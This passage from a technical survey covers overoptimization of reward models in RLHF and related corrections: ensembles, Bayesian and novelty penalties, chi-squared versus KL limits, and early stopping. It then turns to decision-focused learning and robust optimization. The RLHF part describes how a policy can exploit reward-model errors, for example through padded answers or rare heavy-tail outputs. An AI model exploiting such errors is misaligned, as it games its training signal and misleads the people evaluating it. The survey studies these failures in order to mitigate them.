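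The comparison has several weaknesses. Reporting each method's peak is equivalent to stopping every run at the best moment, which nobody can identify without the gold model. This probably helps the uncorrected methods most. The researchers also used gold scores to tune the regret method. They gave the value method the same error budget, and a smaller one would have brought it closer to training without a correction.

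The gold model may itself be a poor guide to quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared two gold models from different model families. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Robust training on preference labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model until it favors the preferred answer in each pair. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds an ambiguity set for the labels because annotators make mistakes.

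A simplified version shows the effect. Let m be the margin by which the language model favors the labeled answer, and p the probability that the label is right. The expected loss is

p log(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>) + (1 − p) log(1 + e<sup>m</sup>).

The two logarithms differ by m, so allowing p to be lower by ρ raises the worst-case loss by ρm. Ordinary training with p = 1 pushes the margin up without limit, but with ρ = 0.1 the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2. In the paper's experiments, the robust method withstood noisy labels better than ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions.

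Two other methods account for uncertainty in different parts of the problem. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared uncertainty sets for stretches of text within an answer, to guard against unfamiliar prompts. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble of models and uses the lowest reward that any of them implies. Allowing for random labeling mistakes helps little if annotators consistently prefer confident wrong answers.

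### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the gold score did not fall under the lowest-score and variance rules, but it fell under the average when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced the fall, but preventing it completely also required a small Kullback–Leibler penalty.

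Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from the worst case over a Kullback–Leibler set. For K reward models with scores r<sub>i</sub>, the combined score is

−β log((1/K) Σ exp(−r<sub>i</sub>/β)).

A very large β gives the average score, and a very small one gives the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the average minus variance/(2β).

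The variance rule can be too pessimistic for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 8 and the other two score it 2. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 2.8. The variance rule subtracts a penalty of 5.8 from the mean of 6.8, which gives 1.0, lower than any of the ten scores. A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

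Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, but the models can share most of a network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three output layers to one reward model and reached a gold score similar to that of three full models.

### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble gives no protection against an error that all its members make. If every reward model adds 2 points to a padded answer, the average and the lowest score are both 2 points too high. The variance stays the same, so a disagreement penalty does not correct the error. The penalty can even make the padded answer more likely to win, by lowering the scores of competing answers on which the models disagree.

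Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal such an error. If padded answers really were 2 points better and the models had no shared error, the models would give the same scores as they do now. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a math problem with a known solution.

Partly shared errors limit the benefit of a larger ensemble. If J reward models have errors with variance σ<sup>2</sup> and average correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

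σ<sup>2</sup>(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The variance of the models' average never falls below ρσ<sup>2</sup>, however many models there are. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

In another test, five reward models were used to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math questions. The language model was weak, and only 37% of the questions had a correct answer among the 32. Selecting by average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single model and 10.8% for each of the lowest-score and variance rules. These differences are within the margin of error, but ensembles of five beat single models on average by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval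 0.3 to 5.8).

### Bayesian reward models and unusual answers

A Bayesian reward model gives each answer a posterior mean and variance. A version that takes little compute treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, which gives a normal posterior without a second model. Hahami and colleagues propose, but do not test, scoring each answer by subtracting the posterior variance divided by 2β from the posterior mean.

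If the posterior were right, maximizing expected quality would require no variance penalty, because selection does not bias a true posterior mean. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes a model in which the score is a true posterior mean. In that model, harder optimization eventually stops improving expected quality but never lowers it. The fall in quality seen in practice therefore indicates that real scores are not true posterior means, and the variance penalty guards against this.

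The safeguard works only if the variance is large where the score is wrong. Standard training makes calibration harder because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. Hahami and colleagues suggest training on the annotators' stated confidence instead.

Another approach measures how unusual an answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the score. They trained the network on answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then tested it on new grade-school problems, harder math (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

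| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the fall on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, the best rule did not use the reward model's score at all, so much of the gain there came from avoiding a bad score. Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top-ranked answer was long, wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th out of 1,000.

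The larger networks made about half as much error on typical answers as the smaller ones, but they were not better detectors and led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they could reproduce unusual answers too.

### Best-of-n sampling and chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty limits how far the whole distribution of answers moves. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why this distance matters. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the initial model's distribution of answers, π the new one, and ε<sup>2</sup> the reward model's mean squared error on answers from π<sub>0</sub>. Define

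C = Σ π(y)<sup>2</sup>/π<sub>0</sub>(y).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the reward model overestimates the average quality under π by at most ε√C. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, apart from a constant factor, so penalizing it limits this overestimate. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of the best policy with a given C by at least ε√C/4.

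For best-of-n sampling, C is n<sup>2</sup>/(2n − 1), or about n/2. At n = 512 the possible overestimate is therefore 16ε. If quality is normally distributed, the benefit of sampling more grows only like √(log n), so the guarantee eventually gets worse as n increases.

Maximizing the average score minus βC/2 gives each answer the probability

π<sub>0</sub>(y) max(0, r(y) − λ)/β,

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer's probability thus grows in proportion to its score above a threshold, whereas under a Kullback–Leibler penalty it grows exponentially. Huang and colleagues draw answers from the initial model and accept each with a probability based on this formula. More draws bring the result closer to this fixed distribution, so quality stops changing instead of falling. On GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy under their method did not fall.

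The chi-squared method's weakness is that it is too cautious. Yu and colleagues report that it struggles to beat best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n. Adam Block worked on both papers.

### Kullback–Leibler penalties and heavy tails

The most common form of mild optimization in this field maximizes the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, proves that this can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

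Suppose an answer's error exceeds t with probability 1/t<sup>3</sup>. A language model could give answers with errors above 10,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10, with almost no change in average quality. The initial model gives such answers with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>, so the divergence is only about

0.001 × log(0.001/10<sup>−12</sup>) ≈ 0.02.

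That divergence, 0.02, is a tenth of the divergence from choosing the better of two random answers. If scores were normally distributed, it could raise the average score by at most 0.2 standard deviations. A chi-squared penalty would prevent the trick, because C would be about a million.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the Kullback–Leibler penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. A search for extreme inputs to one of them found a text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 while raising the average score by only 0.02. If other reward models are similar, heavy tails are not the main reason that quality falls. More likely, it falls because errors depend on the kind of answer, and a Kullback–Leibler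 penalty offers no guarantee against that either.

### Choosing n and stopping early

How far optimization can usefully go depends on the reward model's training data. Aouad and colleagues prove that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). Allowing a divergence much above log(pM) therefore brings no further gain. In best-of-n sampling, this means that n should grow no faster than M.

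They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a linear fit in √M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. With either logarithmic form, the returns to more data diminish quickly, because 500 times as many comparisons raised √(log M) by only 40%.

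Early stopping can also guarantee that each training step raises the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each reward function as a direction and each policy as a point. If the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the measured reward's direction, any step that makes an angle of less than 90° − θ with the measured direction must raise the true reward. Training stops when the next step's angle would be too large.

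The guarantee requires an upper limit on θ, which nobody knows for human preferences. In the paper's simulations of small artificial environments, true reward eventually fell in only 19.3% of cases, so a cautious limit would often stop training while it was still helping. Developers of a language model can instead have people rate answers at several values of n, or at several points in training, and stop where the ratings peak.

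## Choosing among the corrections and decision-focused training

An analyst who can retrain the predictive model can use decision-focused learning instead of correcting the model's estimates. This often lowers average regret, but it helps much less when the analyst needs a realistic forecast or protection from a bad outcome.

### How the SPO+ loss works

Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas designed SPO+, the score that Zhao and colleagues later used to calibrate regret, as a loss for training predictive models. The obvious loss is regret itself, but its slope is zero everywhere except where it jumps, so it gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model. Suppose two routes have true costs of 10 and 12, and the model forecasts 11.5 and 12. The driver correctly picks the first route, so the regret is 0. It stays at 0 until the first route's forecast passes 12, then jumps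 to 2.

With c for the true costs, ĉ for the forecast and x*(c) for the best decision under c, as before, the formula for SPO+ rearranges to

(2ĉ − c)<sup>T</sup>x*(c) − min<sub>x</sub> (2ĉ − c)<sup>T</sup>x.

The costs 2ĉ − c equal c + 2(ĉ − c), the true costs plus twice the forecast error. SPO+ is therefore the regret that the truly best decision would have if these were the true costs. In the example, doubling the errors gives costs of 13 and 12, so the loss is 1 even though the driver chose correctly. Training then lowers the first forecast and raises the second until the right route's forecast cost is lower by a safe margin. The loss is convex in ĉ, and each training step solves the optimization problem once, with costs 2ĉ − c.

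Minimizing regret or SPO+ does not make the modeled value accurate. Adding 100 to both forecasts changes neither loss, because the driver takes exactly one route either way, but it raises the modeled cost from 11.5 to 111.5. A model with low average regret can also make rare, very bad decisions. A regret of 0 on 99 days and 150 on the hundredth averages 1.5, which is lower than a regret of 2 every day. The average regret on the training data is also too optimistic, because training selects the model that makes it low.

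### When ordinary estimation does better

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods on smooth problems with plenty of data. Two of them use a family of probability distributions with an unknown parameter θ. Estimate-then-optimize fits θ by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable, and then optimizes. The integrated method, a form of decision-focused learning, picks the θ whose optimal decision would have had the lowest average cost on the data. The third method, sample average approximation, does not use a family of distributions.

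If the family contains the true distribution, then in the large-sample limit estimate-then-optimize has the lowest regret, followed by the integrated method and then sample average approximation, with ties possible. This ranking holds across the whole distribution of regret, so estimate-then-optimize is the least likely to exceed any given regret threshold.

This is because regret near the best decision grows with the square of the estimation error, so a less variable estimate of θ means less regret. In large samples, maximum likelihood has the smallest variance allowed by the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical limit on the precision of estimates. This does not contradict Lam's theorem that small adjustments cannot beat sample average approximation, because estimate-then-optimize also uses knowledge of the correct family.

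If the model family does not contain the true distribution, the order reverses. Sample average approximation still approaches the best decision, but the integrated method and estimate-then-optimize may have some regret however much data they use. With enough data, the integrated method's regret is no larger than that of estimate-then-optimize.

Scarf's stocking problem, with normally distributed demand, illustrates both cases. If the shop knows that the standard deviation is 30 and has n days of records, estimating the mean gives an average regret of about 42/n. The integrated method, which here amounts to ordering the 80th percentile of recorded demand, gives about 86/n. The results below assume that the shop has unlimited data but wrongly believes the standard deviation is 15.

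| Method | Estimated mean demand | Order | Modeled profit | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate-then-optimize | 100 | 112.6 | 758 | 708 |
| Integrated | 112.6 | 125.2 | 859 | 716 |

The integrated method finds the best order by misestimating the mean in a way that cancels the other mistake. But its forecast overstates profit by 143 instead of 50.

In simulations by Elmachtoub and colleagues, the same orderings appeared with only 10 to 50 observations and reversed gradually as the assumed model became less accurate. They warn that when data are limited, estimates of a correct model with many parameters may be too noisy, so a simpler, slightly wrong model can do better.

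### Training the uncertainty set

Decision-focused training can also shape an uncertainty set. Wang and colleagues train sets to produce good decisions instead of high coverage, but they prove that this brings no benefit in one important case. In that case, the unknowns are normal, the objective is linear in them and is the only uncertain part of the problem, and the analyst wants the best average over the worst 10% of outcomes. An ellipsoid built from the true mean and covariance, with a radius of 1.755 standard deviations, is already optimal there.

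With several uncertain constraints, training can help by choosing how to divide the risk among them. Suppose a shop needs a 90% chance of having enough of both its products, and each standard deviation of extra stock costs 1 for the first product and 4 for the second. An ordinary uncertainty set gives each product 1.63 standard deviations of extra stock. The cheapest plan gives the first product 2.13 and the second 1.37, which cuts the cost of the extra stock by 6.6%.

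Wang and colleagues first compared the methods on a simulated two-product stocking problem. A decision-focused point forecast, with no uncertainty set, had the lowest average cost, but the realized cost exceeded the modeled cost in 38% of test cases. Adding a penalty for bad cases during training reduced this to 27%. They calibrated the robust methods so that this would happen in about 10% of cases. The point forecast's modeled cost is not a safe upper limit, but the 38% rate is not evidence of bias, because even an unbiased forecast of the average cost can be too low half the time.

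The difference matters more when a constraint has to hold. In a simulated portfolio of ten stocks, each stock and each sector had a limit on its loss. The table gives averages over ten runs with 300 training cases each. Returns and losses cover only the cases in which every limit held.

| Method | Cases that broke a limit | Average return | Average loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid that ignores market conditions | 9.6% | 3.2% | 11.4% |
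| Ellipsoid fitted for accuracy | 10.5% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| Ellipsoid from the exact mean and covariance | 9.7% | 7.1% | 10.4% |
| Ellipsoid trained on decisions | 11.8% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| Wasserstein ball around similar past cases | 5.1% | 4.4% | 13.7% |
| Decision-focused point forecast, no set | 21.4% | 17.4% | 2.5% |

The last row looks best only because it leaves out the fifth of cases that broke a limit. Among the ellipsoids, most of the improvement came from using market conditions, which raised the average return by about 4 points. Training on decisions added another 1.7 points, though part of that may come from slightly more frequent violations. Better estimation cannot explain this gain, because the ellipsoid built from the exact mean and covariance gave a lower return. Training and tuning the decision-focused ellipsoid took about 25 minutes, compared with 4 for the one fitted for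 accuracy.

In a second problem, where a warehouse supplied ten shops, the plan based on the point forecast broke a constraint in every test case. Training a linear ellipsoid on decisions raised average profit by 3% overall and by 37% in the worst 10% of cases. All of these tests used synthetic data.

Abhilash Chenreddy and Erick Delage proposed a related method, end-to-end conditional robust optimization, in 2024. It trains ellipsoidal uncertainty sets for both a good worst-case objective and the right coverage in each context. The protection holds only if the trained set reaches that coverage, and as Wang and colleagues point out, Chenreddy and Delage checked this only in experiments.

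### Training a model of the whole distribution

*Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the point forecast with a generative model that draws many possible outcomes for each case. The optimizer picks the decision with the best average result over the worst fraction α of those outcomes. The training loss adds that decision's regret to an ordinary measure of how well the model fits the data.

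Their main comparison used α = 1, so it measured ordinary average regret as a percentage of the best achievable value. The table shows six of the 14 tests. Degree refers to the polynomial used to generate the data, and Diff-DRO is a decision-focused method with a distributionally robust optimizer.

| Test | Predict-then-optimize | SPO+ | Diff-DRO | Gen-DFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, degree 2 | 16.9 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
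| Knapsack, degree 4 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Knapsack, degree 6 | 21.7 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Shortest path, degree 8 | 45.8 | 81.8 | 39.8 | 13.4 |
| Energy scheduling | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Hospital beds for COVID-19 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

Gen-DFL had the lowest regret in 12 of the 14 tests, but any lead it had on the knapsack and hospital problems was small compared with the variation between runs. Predict-then-optimize beat SPO+ in five tests, so decision-focused training doesn't always lead to better decisions, even on average. The specification theorem doesn't predict these results, because the samples were finite and SPO+ is only an upper bound on regret.

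Unlike predict-then-optimize, Gen-DFL models the whole distribution and trains on decisions. A separate test suggests that training on decisions matters, because regret was highest when the researchers removed the decision term from the loss. For the energy and hospital problems, they calculated regret with another model fitted to the data, so an error in that model would distort the comparison.

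### The methods side by side

| Method | Source of error addressed | What the analyst must know | Guarantee | Typical cost in expected performance | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Noise in the estimates, especially unequal noise | Standard errors, and a prior or many similar cases | No disappointment on average if the prior is right | None with a good prior, and often a gain | Winners still disappoint, or do much better than their shrunken estimates |
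| Uncertainty set | Parameters that differ from their estimates | Which values are plausible | The constraint holds for every value in the set | Often 1–2%, but large if the set is too big | No feasible solution, or a decision that ignores the data |
| Distributional robustness | Wrong probabilities and changed conditions | A center, a suitable distance and a radius | The expected value is at least the guaranteed value if the set contains the truth | Small at first, then rising faster than the radius | Held-out averages often fall below the guaranteed value, or always far exceed it |
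| Conformal set | Forecast errors of unknown distribution | Past forecasts and outcomes exchangeable with the next case | The chosen coverage, averaged over cases | Rises with coverage and with the number of unknowns | Low coverage on recent cases or on the options that win |
| Mild optimization | Harms missing from the objective | A trusted base distribution | Expected hidden harm at most 1/q times the base level | Often large, because it passes over the best options | The base distribution is already harmful, or only rare actions work |
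| Decision-focused learning | Model errors that lead to bad decisions | The decision problem, and past cases with full outcomes | None for a single decision | None if it corrects a wrong model, some extra regret if the model was right | Frequent constraint violations, or no gain over ordinary estimation on held-out cases |

The three-project example gives the following results for the estimates of 10, 12 and 14. The last column uses the investor's prior.

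| Method | Decision | Modeled or guaranteed value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal solution | All in C | 14.00 | 8.74 |
| Shrinkage | All in A | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| Box of one standard error | All in A | 9.00 | 9.80 |
| Ellipsoid, or rescaled Wasserstein ball, of radius 1 | 70% A, 21% B, 9% C | 9.47 | 9.63 |
| Euclidean Wasserstein ball of radius 4 | 31% B, 69% C | 10.35 | 8.96 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball around the posterior, √(2r) = 1 | 91% A, 9% B | 8.88 | 9.77 |
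| Conformal box, 90% coverage, normal errors | All in A | 7.89 | 9.80 |
| Conformal regret set, threshold 20 | 13% A, 33% B, 53% C | Regret at most 11.7 | 9.11 |
| Quantilizer on the estimates, q = 2/3 | B or C at random | 13.00 | 9.09 |
| Quantilizer on the posterior means, q = 2/3 | A or B at random | 9.62 | 9.62 |
| Decision-focused learning, unlimited past rounds | All in A | Could be anything | 9.80 |

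The last row assumes the investor has records of many past rounds and fits a straight line for each project, predicting its return from its estimate. Lines fitted for accuracy would have slopes of 0.90, 0.36 and 0.12, which are the shrinkage factors, so ordinary regression on similar past cases shrinks the estimates automatically. Fitting the lines to minimize regret would also lead the investor to choose A, but the predicted return could be far from 9.80.

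The example favors shrinkage because the investor knows the correct prior. An investor who believed the prior standard deviation was 6 instead of 3 would choose B and expect 10.77, although its expected value is 9.44. The box of one standard error needs no prior and still selects A.

### A decision procedure

1. Measure the gap on held-out data and find out how reliable each estimate is. If the estimates are equally reliable and no constraint is at risk, keep the decision and correct only the forecast.
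2. If the errors are unequal and similar past cases exist, shrink the estimates first. Without such cases, try several plausible priors and see whether the choice changes.
3. If a constraint must hold, as with a truck's weight limit, add an uncertainty set for the quantities in that constraint. The objective can still use expected values, unless a bad result there would also be intolerable.
4. Where past cases resemble the next one, set the size of the uncertainty set by conformal calibration. If conditions are changing, enlarge the set by a judgment of how far they may move, or keep adjusting it if feedback is quick.
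5. If the objective may omit something harmful, limit the search to options close to what trusted people already do.
6. Consider decision-focused training if the model is clearly wrong in ways that affect decisions and there are many past cases with full outcomes. Keep it only if it beats ordinary estimation on held-out cases.
7. Test the whole procedure on data that none of these steps used. Compare the average result with the forecast, and count how often the guarantee failed.

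An online shop choosing among tested features may need only the first two steps. A power company scheduling generators needs the third and probably the fourth. A developer training a language model against a reward model has good reason to take the fifth step, because the reward model may score padded answers too highly.

### Sound combinations and double corrections

Shrinkage and an uncertainty set work well together if the set uses the posterior means and posterior standard deviations. Using posterior means with the original standard errors counts the same noise twice. In the three-project example, shrinkage lowers the estimate for C from 14 to 8.74. A box extending one posterior standard deviation either side of the posterior mean then gives C a worst case of 5.93, but a box extending one original standard error gives 0.74.

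Subtracting a bootstrap estimate of the gap after shrinking also corrects twice. The bootstrap estimate of the gap was 3.9 for the raw estimates, and subtracting this from A's posterior mean would give a forecast of 5.9, far below its expected value of 9.80. GiveWell made the same objection to Haber's proposal to rank programs by a low percentile.

Shrinkage followed by a quantilizer is a sound combination, because the two address different errors.

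Decision-focused training works well with an uncertainty set if the analyst calibrates the set on fresh data after training. In Wang and colleagues' stocking problem, ordering too much was costly, so training shifted the point forecast toward low demand. Adding a margin calculated for the original forecast would guard against low demand twice. Calibrating the set on the trained model's errors avoids this because those errors already reflect the shift.

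The scores used to build a conformal set already include estimation error, so adding a separate margin for that error makes the set too large. A margin for a future change in conditions does not double-count error in this way, because past scores do not reflect that change.
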